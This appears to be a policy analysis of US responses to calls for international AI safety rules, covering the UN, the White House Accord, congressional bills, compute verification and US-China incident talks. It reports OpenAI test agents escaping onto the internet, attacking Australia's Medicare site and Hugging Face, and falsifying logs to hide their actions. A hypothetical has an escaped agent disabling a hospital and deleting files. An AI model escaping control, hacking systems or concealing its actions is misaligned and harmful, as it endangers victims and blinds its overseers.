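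On 23 September, Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were more specific about these rules. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, quotes them as wanting "evolving limits" on how far AI surpasses people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each new threshold of ability. They thought shared standards were essential because more cautious companies would otherwise lose out to competitors.

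The day before the Security Council meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks, and he called for a multilateral framework for managing those risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

None of these appeals, as reported, specified a treaty, but researchers have written a complete draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a group of countries in limiting the computing power used to train models until developers could safely build AI that exceeds human abilities.

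The requests differ a great deal in what the United States would have to do:

| Request | Who made it | What the United States would have to do | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on risks and incidents | Guterres | Collect reports from developers and pass them on to other governments | None directly |
| Tools for pacing and verification | Signatories of the July letter | Support research with other countries | None until governments use the tools |
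| A coordinated slowdown | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI | Agree on limits with other governments and get American developers to respect them | Slower in every country that takes part |
| A treaty | Researchers, in their 2025 draft | Accept a legal duty, restrict training at home and allow checks | No larger training runs until they are safe |

A president could grant the first two requests as political commitments, without Congress, though legally requiring companies to report incidents would take a statute. A coordinated slowdown could also begin as a political commitment, but it would last only as long as the companies and governments wanted it to.

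In the Medicare case, an Australian government website was hacked in June, but the public did not learn until September that an American company's software was responsible. An agreement on reporting incidents might have required Washington to warn Australia as soon as it knew. It would not have prevented the attack, and it would have helped little if the company had not noticed what its agent was doing. Washington and Beijing set up a channel for AI incidents in September.

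### The answer at the United Nations and in Shenzhen

Trump answered the appeals on 22 September in his speech to the General Assembly. He said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all", but also said the government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice and use existing law where necessary.

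In the same speech Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it "sound fake". This has confused the debate, since researchers use "superintelligence" for a possible future AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, while Trump uses his term for all AI, including chatbots. When one American politician promises to win the race for superintelligence and another proposes to ban it, they are talking about different things.

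Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, gave a fuller explanation at the Security Council the next day. He accepted international dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", Anews reported. He argued that the United States had already acted to keep AI development safe, so there was no reason to pause it or add global structures. According to MeriTalk, he cited testing new models with their developers, clearinghouses where organisations coordinate fixes for software flaws, and guidance on how existing criminal law applies to AI.

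Kratsios had already told the Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. This time he relied more on examples of what the government was doing at home. The examples are real, but two depend on voluntary cooperation. The third may not fit the July attack well, because the main federal law on hacking punishes people who intend to break in, and OpenAI had not told its agents to attack anyone.

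On 19 November, Trump repeated his opposition to international AI rules at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he said, adding that "we won't allow that to happen, frankly", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that required careful management. He took the risks more seriously than in September, when he had mocked warnings about them.

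These speeches are not binding. They set out what American diplomats should refuse, and the president can change his mind without asking Congress. They also overstate what the United States can prevent, because it has no veto in the General Assembly. Two days after Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the United States accepted a mandate to draft an international instrument in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where it does have a veto.

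In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) wrote that the White House and its allies were "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. By late September, the White House had largely lost the support of the heads of the main American developers on this issue. A year earlier, they had been more useful allies against regulation. This isolation doesn't show that the White House was wrong, and the company heads have their own interests.

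### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. The Accord is two pages long and creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding.

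The companies promised four layers of checks on frontier models. On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force, and the White House announced a set of dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

| What the Accord asks for | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and whether it behaves as intended, and that stop it from hacking or entering systems unexpectedly | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
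| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent auditor or evaluator from outside | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates improve on the September text because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired its auditor, but the content is still thin. The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord*, so each company can choose both. Two auditors could test similar models differently and reach different conclusions, as the US, British and Singaporean institutes did at first in 2024. The published milestones also do not require auditors to report their findings to the government or the public. A company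 that missed every date would face some embarrassment and might anger the president, but it would not be fined.

The Accord also covers only its signatories. Amazon, which presented a large open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December, did not sign, and neither did Microsoft, which also develops models. No foreign government is a party, so none can ask for an audit report or complain about a breach.

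The Accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also agreed to meet regularly and set common standards. In October the White House launched the Super Intelligence Force to put the Accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the companies set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

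American finance has a body of this kind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It is a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers and can expel those who break them, and in most cases a broker must belong to it to deal with the public. It has this power because federal law gives it a role and a government commission supervises it. A similar body for AI developers would be much stronger than the Accord, but without a statute a company could leave it.

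In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticised the idea of letting the industry police itself. He was writing about Amodei's essay, two weeks before the Accord, but his argument applies to both. He agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse. He saw this as a reason for regulation, which changes what is profitable, and not for trusting a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His point about incentives is sound, but it doesn't show that Amodei's proposals are bad, and Amodei did ask governments to require other companies to follow the first step.

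Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, Phillips reported, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on later ones. A promise that slows the company's own work is easier to believe than a statement of principle, though Anthropic can still end it at any time.

### Congress and public opinion

Kratsios told the Security Council that the American people's representatives would "legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf". Several members of Congress have tried. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, a few hours before the company heads spoke at the Security Council. The bill would:

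- permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities at most tasks, or that could plan the destruction or disempowerment of humanity
- pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules
- require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model
- punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders said that the bill would also direct the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence everywhere, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). Congress can tell the executive to seek an agreement, but the president conducts the negotiations, and a president who opposed the aim could hold a few meetings and report that they had failed. The bill's domestic rules would matter more to other governments than this instruction, because they would give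 the United States a law to enforce whatever it agreed to, which any treaty on frontier models would need.

Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor on 2 December and plans to reintroduce the bill in the session that starts in January 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

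Two bipartisan proposals are narrower and, as reported, concern American developers rather than agreements with other states. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. It would turn part of the Accord into law.

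Both Republicans and Democrats have expressed reluctance about a treaty. In December 2023, during Biden's presidency, Pope Francis asked for a binding treaty on AI. Mark Warner, the Democratic senator who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, replied that there was "more work to do at the national level" first, according to Fox Business' *US senator tells Pope Francis to slow his roll on AI regulation*.

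Public opinion on an international agreement is unclear. In his December speech, Sanders cited polls in which most Americans said that Congress was doing too little to regulate AI and that they did not want data centres in their communities. The Common Dreams account gives neither the sample sizes nor the wording of the questions. People who want stricter American rules or oppose local data centres also do not necessarily want the United States to sign an agreement with China.

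### Should each country decide for itself?

Kratsios said that Americans would make their own laws, then told the other governments, "You should do the same for your people." The principle is attractive because voters can remove a bad legislature but not an international official, and because countries want different things from AI.

An agreement does not have to take the decision away from legislatures, though. A treaty on AI would bind the United States only with its consent, and the country could withdraw later. A country uses its sovereignty when it exchanges promises with a rival, much as it does when it signs a trade deal. The objection is stronger against a body that could make new rules by majority vote, but neither the companies nor Guterres asked for one.

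National laws also have limited reach. Australia's parliament can make hacking Medicare a crime, but it has little say over how a company in California tests its agents, and the harm came from the test. If every country legislates only for its own people, Australians have to rely on American law to protect them. Congress has passed no general law on the testing of frontier models, and the White House is not asking for one. That weakens the argument the administration could make, that Washington has every reason to stop such attacks because American companies were among the victims.

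Warner's argument for putting domestic rules before an international agreement is more persuasive than the argument from sovereignty, because a government that cannot make its own developers test their models has little to offer in a negotiation. But that order only helps if the government adopts domestic rules, and three years after Warner spoke it had not.

### Would a global regulator slow progress?

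Kratsios said that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator". Neither the July letter nor Guterres's request for information proposed a global regulator, so his statement does not address either one. Research into verification would cost some money but would not delay any models.

The objection that it would slow progress is fair against a coordinated slowdown, since that is its purpose. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay will mean deaths that AI could have prevented. He thinks a delay is worth it because current models are good enough to study, so an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the chance of a disaster. Nobody can estimate the deaths from delay or the reduction in risk with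 much confidence.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues took a middle position. They were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its harms, especially since governments might regulate badly or concentrate power in a few companies. They still wanted the United States to prepare, using measures that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be small. They argued, in a point that should appeal to opponents of regulation, that if AI causes serious disruption and the government has no plan, an angry public may demand crude measures such as a broad ban on new data centres.

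The administration has also slowed American companies itself. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, and Fortune reported that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted versions. Developers had no published threshold for predicting these decisions. Clear international standards might be less disruptive than such decisions, but companies might also face both.

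### Does the leader lose by holding back?

Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If so, any limit on AI helps the country that is behind.

Amodei accepts much of this. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and he has argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The researchers who drafted the 2025 agreement listed the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks, but accepted it because they considered a race more dangerous.

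In mid-2026, American and British government testers put the best Chinese open models about four to seven months behind the leading American ones in cyber skills. If American companies alone took the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes for, that lead would probably disappear, while Anthropic's six-week delay would use up only part of it. These projections are guesses at best, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might also slow down if the Americans did. They support Trump's argument against a long American slowdown without China, but not against one that China joins, since the lead could then stay roughly as it is.

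This is a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios made in its headline. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both might prefer that neither raced. The usual solution is an agreement with a way to detect cheating. Fist and colleagues therefore see no conflict between competing and negotiating. They want to extend the American lead, partly to have more influence in talks, while keeping diplomacy open. China might respond to a growing American lead by trying harder to catch up, as the United States would in its place.

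In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questioned whether the lead is as decisive as Trump and Amodei assume. He agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asked which abilities the lead is in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asked why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant. This last question is the hardest for Trump's argument, because winning the race gains little if the winner cannot control what it has built.

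### What inspectors could check

Trump and Kratsios said little about verification in their reported speeches, but it is the objection that most worries supporters of an agreement. Amodei included it in the wording of his third step. The 2025 draft would rely mainly on tracking AI chips to verify compliance.

Chips are a good place to start because the most advanced ones come from very few factories, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Large data centres are also hard to hide. They need a great deal of electricity and cooling, and satellites can photograph the buildings. Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can work out the largest model it could train. The amount of computation is

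number of chips × operations per second of each chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × time in seconds.

A site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed. If an agreement set its limit at 10^25 operations, the site could exceed it in about a month, and inspectors would have to monitor how the owner used the chips. A secret site with 1,000 chips would need about ten months to reach the same limit, so it would be less dangerous than a large one.

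That safety margin shrinks over time. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, the hidden site needs only five months. Nobody outside can see the improvement, because it may be a few pages of code. An agreement would have to lower its limits as methods improve, and governments would argue about how fast they were improving.

Counting chips also does not show how they are being used. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run AI agents that do research, and these uses look much alike from outside. This is a serious gap because the signatories of the July letter were most worried about AI that does AI research, and a limit on large training runs would cover only part of that work. Inspectors would also struggle to find a stolen copy of a model or detect a small amount of further training that removes its safeguards.

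Such things can only be checked from inside the company. Amodei called his embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. They could read internal records and see whether a company had stopped a project. This is much harder to arrange between rival countries. The United States would be unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read the records of Anthropic or OpenAI, and China would feel the same about its own companies. The 2025 draft acknowledged that verification could leak sensitive information.

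Governments could probably check a limit on very large training runs if they could first agree on where the chips are. They could not yet check a promise to slow down automated research without giving a rival more access than either side would accept. On present evidence, the objection is strong against an immediate and comprehensive agreement.

This is a poor reason to refuse the July letter, whose signatories were asking for help with this problem. Fist and colleagues also recommended faster work on verification technology for countries that distrust each other. The White House has less reason to object to such work than its speeches suggest. In 2025, Trump proposed an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons, and his Action Plan called for a study of location tracking in advanced chips to catch smugglers who evade export controls. Location tracking would also be useful for checking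 compliance with an agreement.

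## Talks with China on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, the United States and China have held a meeting on AI in Geneva, agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, and planned a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their commitments are all political, and the most recent is known only from an American official's spoken account. The two countries have never let each other inspect an AI developer, and their talks on AI have not come close to proposing it.

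### Geneva and the nuclear statement

At a meeting in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Their officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans, from the White House and the State Department, said beforehand that they were not seeking technical cooperation. According to the White House, the Americans explained their approach to AI safety and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology companies. The meeting produced no joint statement.

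Presidents Biden and Xi got further on 16 November 2024, at the APEC summit in Lima. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The statement does not legally bind Trump or Xi, because nobody signed a treaty and the Senate did not vote on it. Neither country can check whether the other is following it.

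The wording is also narrow, because it does not cover AI that supplies the information for a launch decision. Suppose a warning system uses AI to interpret radar data and reports incoming missiles to a president. If the president then orders a launch, a human has made the decision, even if the report was wrong and left only minutes to think. The statement still had some value because China had not previously made this promise together with the United States, and a government that later broke it would have to explain why.

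The two governments had discussed a second round of the Geneva talks, but none took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Trump invited Xi to Washington for the autumn. Observers had expected AI safety to come up. Specialists consulted by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the channels announced there were. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and argued that the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments.

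Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led the American preparations for the talks about dangerous software, probably because he was already handling trade with China. He was not an obvious advocate of cooperation. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He also told a House committee that Chinese developers "distill" American models, meaning they train their own models on those models' answers, and called the term "a polite scientific word for steal" (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

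By 16 September Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). He met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng that weekend and called the talks "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). They discussed a formal way to communicate about AI agents that get out of control and about cyberattacks by non-government groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). These were sensible subjects to start with, since either country could be the victim and neither government would have ordered the attack.

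Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening the White House published its results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
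| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | The same, for AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |

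The texts match closely except for the term they use. The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the State Council wrote "AI" throughout the passage. The difference could be harmless, but under researchers' narrower definition of "super intelligence", an incident with one of today's agents would not count. The governments would benefit from agreeing on what the channel covers before they need it.

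The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, a few hours before the White House published its text. That description is still fair in legal terms, since the two sides promised to exchange views and open a line of communication but set no standard that a developer or an army would have to meet. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

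### Bessent's speech and the November exchange

Bessent described the plan in more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". But he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

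The promise about testing goes beyond the September texts, in which the two sides agreed only to discuss risks and benefits. It could help because China is outside the Network of AI safety institutes, and Chinese and American testers have no common method. The two sides could safely begin with general methods, such as how to record a model's settings or check what an agent did while completing a task. Questions that test a model's knowledge of biological weapons would be much harder to share, since they could help a weapons programme. A good exchange would also need the American institute's experts, and the institute had no permanent head that autumn.

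It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent had said the dialogue would advance at the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, held alongside the APEC summit on 18 and 19 November. The presidents discussed AI there on 19 November and, in the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on it, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That met the deadline if a conversation between presidents counts, but reports of the summit don't describe the separate session that Bessent's speech had led people to expect, in which officials would compare recent incidents or testing methods.

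The channel had not visibly opened either. More than six weeks after the September summit, Bessent was still saying that the two countries were establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told the American business channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a limit to military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the limit in two ways. He first said that people should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and ruled out autonomous SI "for major military actions". He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

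These are different promises. Read literally, a rule for "any" military decision would forbid a ship's gun from firing automatically at an incoming missile, and neither navy seems likely to accept that. A rule for major operations is more plausible, but someone would have to define "major" and decide whether it includes a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity, which involves no troops but could start a war.

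"Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" of 2024. An officer who approves a campaign and then lets software choose the targets for a week has been involved, and so has one who has a few seconds to confirm each target. However, the understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, so it would be a real advance in scope. It would probably change little in American practice, given the Pentagon's existing policy.

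The understanding rests on Bessent's account and appears in no joint text. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention military operations. RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's communiqué also referred to keeping AI under human control, and that the White House had not yet issued its own. American delegates at the weapons talks in Geneva said that week that the presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but they represent the same government as Bessent, so their statement does not confirm that China agreed.

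Neither the 2024 statement nor the Shenzhen understanding has legal weight, but both governments published the 2024 statement in nearly the same words. Until they do the same for the Shenzhen understanding, a Chinese general could deny that it exists.

### Did Trump say that both leaders want regulation?

Trump often spoke against working with China on AI safety in 2026. He called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews. Chinese officials and state-backed media, in contrast, accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He had rejected calls for cooperation within days of the summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI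 safety* (2026).

On 19 November Trump seemed to change his mind. He told Fox News that he and Xi favoured moderate regulation for safety reasons and wanted to work together on sensible rules, according to *Trump*, a Reuters report in German (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen, 2026). A Bloomberg article carried by Mint also attributed the claim to Fox News. Trump had told APEC leaders the same day that he opposed "globalist" regulation, so it was reasonable to wonder whether the interview had been misreported.

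The next day, Trump told reporters at the White House that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Trump did say it, but it is less certain that Xi agreed to regulation. When asked about the interview, the Chinese embassy in Washington spoke of stronger coordination to keep the technology under human control, according to Shakil and colleagues. Chinese diplomats have used similar wording in several forums, and they could accept it without accepting any particular rule.

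Trump's rejection of global governance and his promise that week of joint rules with his main rival are compatible if he objects to who makes the rules. He can refuse any sentence he dislikes in an agreement with Xi, but he could be outvoted in the General Assembly. A bilateral agreement would not satisfy a country like Australia, which suffered an attack by an American company's agent and would have no part in the guardrails. Domestic politics may also have mattered. KJZZ noted that Trump had just replaced his cyber director because of growing technology outages in the United States.

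### An example: an AI agent disables a hospital

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on. To see how it might be used, suppose an American company is testing an agent that escapes onto the internet, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The agent breaks into a hospital in Chengdu and deletes files to hide what it did, and the patient records system stops working. It is 9 a.m. on a Monday in December in Chengdu and 8 p.m. on Sunday in Washington. Surgeons are postponing operations, and investigators can see only that the attack comes from American servers.

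Nobody in the US government ordered this, but Chinese officials have no way to know that. The channel would let Washington tell them before they decide to retaliate. For that to work, five things have to happen:

| Step | What it requires here | What the two governments have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the failure and traces it to an AI agent | Undefined; left to each country |
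| Domestic reporting | The company tells the US government | Undefined; the texts mention no duty on companies |
| Threshold for notice | US officials decide that the case is serious enough to tell Beijing | Undefined |
| Contact point | An office in Washington reaches one in Beijing that can act | Undefined; the White House named no agency |
| Protection of secrets | The warning helps the hospital without giving away too much | Undefined |

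The public texts establish only that there should be a communication channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, noted that the White House had not given a starting date.

The company might be the first to notice, or might not notice at all. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the agents in the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face tried to conceal their actions by falsifying logs. The Medicare break-in took about three months to become public, which is longer than a hospital can wait.

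Even a company that notices an embarrassing failure at once may hesitate to report it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States that would take a law, and the administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Its ability to keep a promise to warn China therefore depends on companies' willingness to report incidents to the government.

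The experts VOA interviewed had different ideas about the threshold. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Under that rule, Washington might have to call as soon as the agent broke into any Chinese site, perhaps hours before it reached the hospital. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and he also gave the example of a hospital shutting down. His rule would lead to fewer calls, but in this case the call would come after the records had failed.

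A channel with two levels would probably work better than either rule alone. Technical staff could exchange warnings about small break-ins every week, and senior officials would hear about the serious ones. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said that the leaders of both countries should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

The contact point is harder to set up than it sounds, because someone has to answer outside working hours, understand the technical details and have the authority to share them. Bessent's Treasury has led the talks, but it is not an obvious place to read attack logs. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps inside the existing AI safety institutes. The US institute has the right skills and would be a natural choice, but it is small and would need permission to speak to a Chinese counterpart at any hour.

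The hardest decision is what to put in the warning. The hospital's technicians need to know which addresses the agent is using, how to shut it down, and which software flaw let it in. But American hospitals may run the same software, and Chinese hackers could use the flaw against them. The company will also not want to reveal how its agent works. Washington could send the addresses and shutdown instructions at once and hold back the rest until the software's maker has fixed the flaw. Triolo thought how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, and the governments have published no rules for protecting it.

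Beijing then has to believe the warning. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could use the same channel to claim it was an accident. Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI, but the victim usually can't tell at first which one has happened. Officials who had already exchanged a dozen honest reports about minor incidents would be easier to believe.

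The case is harder when the model is Chinese and the target is American. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a criminal in a third country could run one as an agent on his own computers and use it to disable a hospital in Ohio. Neither the model's developer nor the Chinese government would know about the attack, so Beijing could not warn anyone, and a channel between the two governments would help only with the investigation afterwards.

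### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, while Bessent was preparing for Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). It followed a scandal over allegations of Chinese spying at Nvidia, which Beijing called groundless.

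According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so Bessent's department was responsible for both the dialogue and the new controls. He saw no conflict and said that keeping humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can still buy, and it requires a licence. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but that the Chinese would then make them themselves.

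The controls give China a reason to make its cooperation conditional, even though rivals can compete and still warn each other about accidents, as Washington and Moscow did for most of the Cold War. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rule that week, according to The Straits Times. In July 2024 China had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, although those talks were in both countries' interest. It could also suspend the AI dialogue, and would lose little by doing so as long as the dialogue has produced nothing it values.

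### A step towards rules, a crisis tool or a gesture?

There is some reason to see these talks as a first step towards rules. Trump has promised joint guardrails, and Bessent wants to compare ways of testing models before release. Berkowitz reported that some people compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That Cold War precedent is encouraging because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the link in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later.

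The precedent is weaker than it looks, because negotiations on nuclear testing had been going on for years and the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened Washington and Moscow into taking them seriously. The September texts do not commit Washington or Beijing to negotiate rules on AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. He argued that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes any limit hard for it to accept. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

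The September texts fit better with a crisis channel, which a government can want while rejecting rules. The channel would not restrict what American developers build, and each government would remain free to decide what to say. This is consistent with Trump's stated policy, including his opposition to global AI rules at the United Nations and at APEC, and with Bessent's insistence that the competition will continue. The channel would also be worth the effort, since avoiding one misunderstanding after an attack on a hospital could do more good than a long declaration.

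However, a crisis tool is useful only if both countries use it during a crisis, and their record is poor. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers and China refused. Kelly and colleagues wrote in the title of their article that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The 2024 Geneva meeting did not create that habit, and no second round followed.

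Sceptics can fairly call the talks a gesture so far. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, thought the three summits of 2026 had served Xi's aim, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". KJZZ also found more agreements to continue discussions than concrete changes. The channel has no public starting date, contact office or list of incidents, and the understanding on military decisions does not appear in any document that both governments have endorsed.

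The dialogue was only two months old in late November, so slow progress alone doesn't prove that the talks are empty. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start a conversation about risk, and the presidents have at least done that. The September agreement looks like a design for a crisis tool that nobody has yet shown to exist. The governments could easily answer the sceptics by naming the two offices and holding a test call, and neither would have to accept a rule on AI. Trump's guardrails would need much more, beginning with a text. He and Xi had a chance to start on one in December, when they were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

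## What Washington offers other states, and how they have responded

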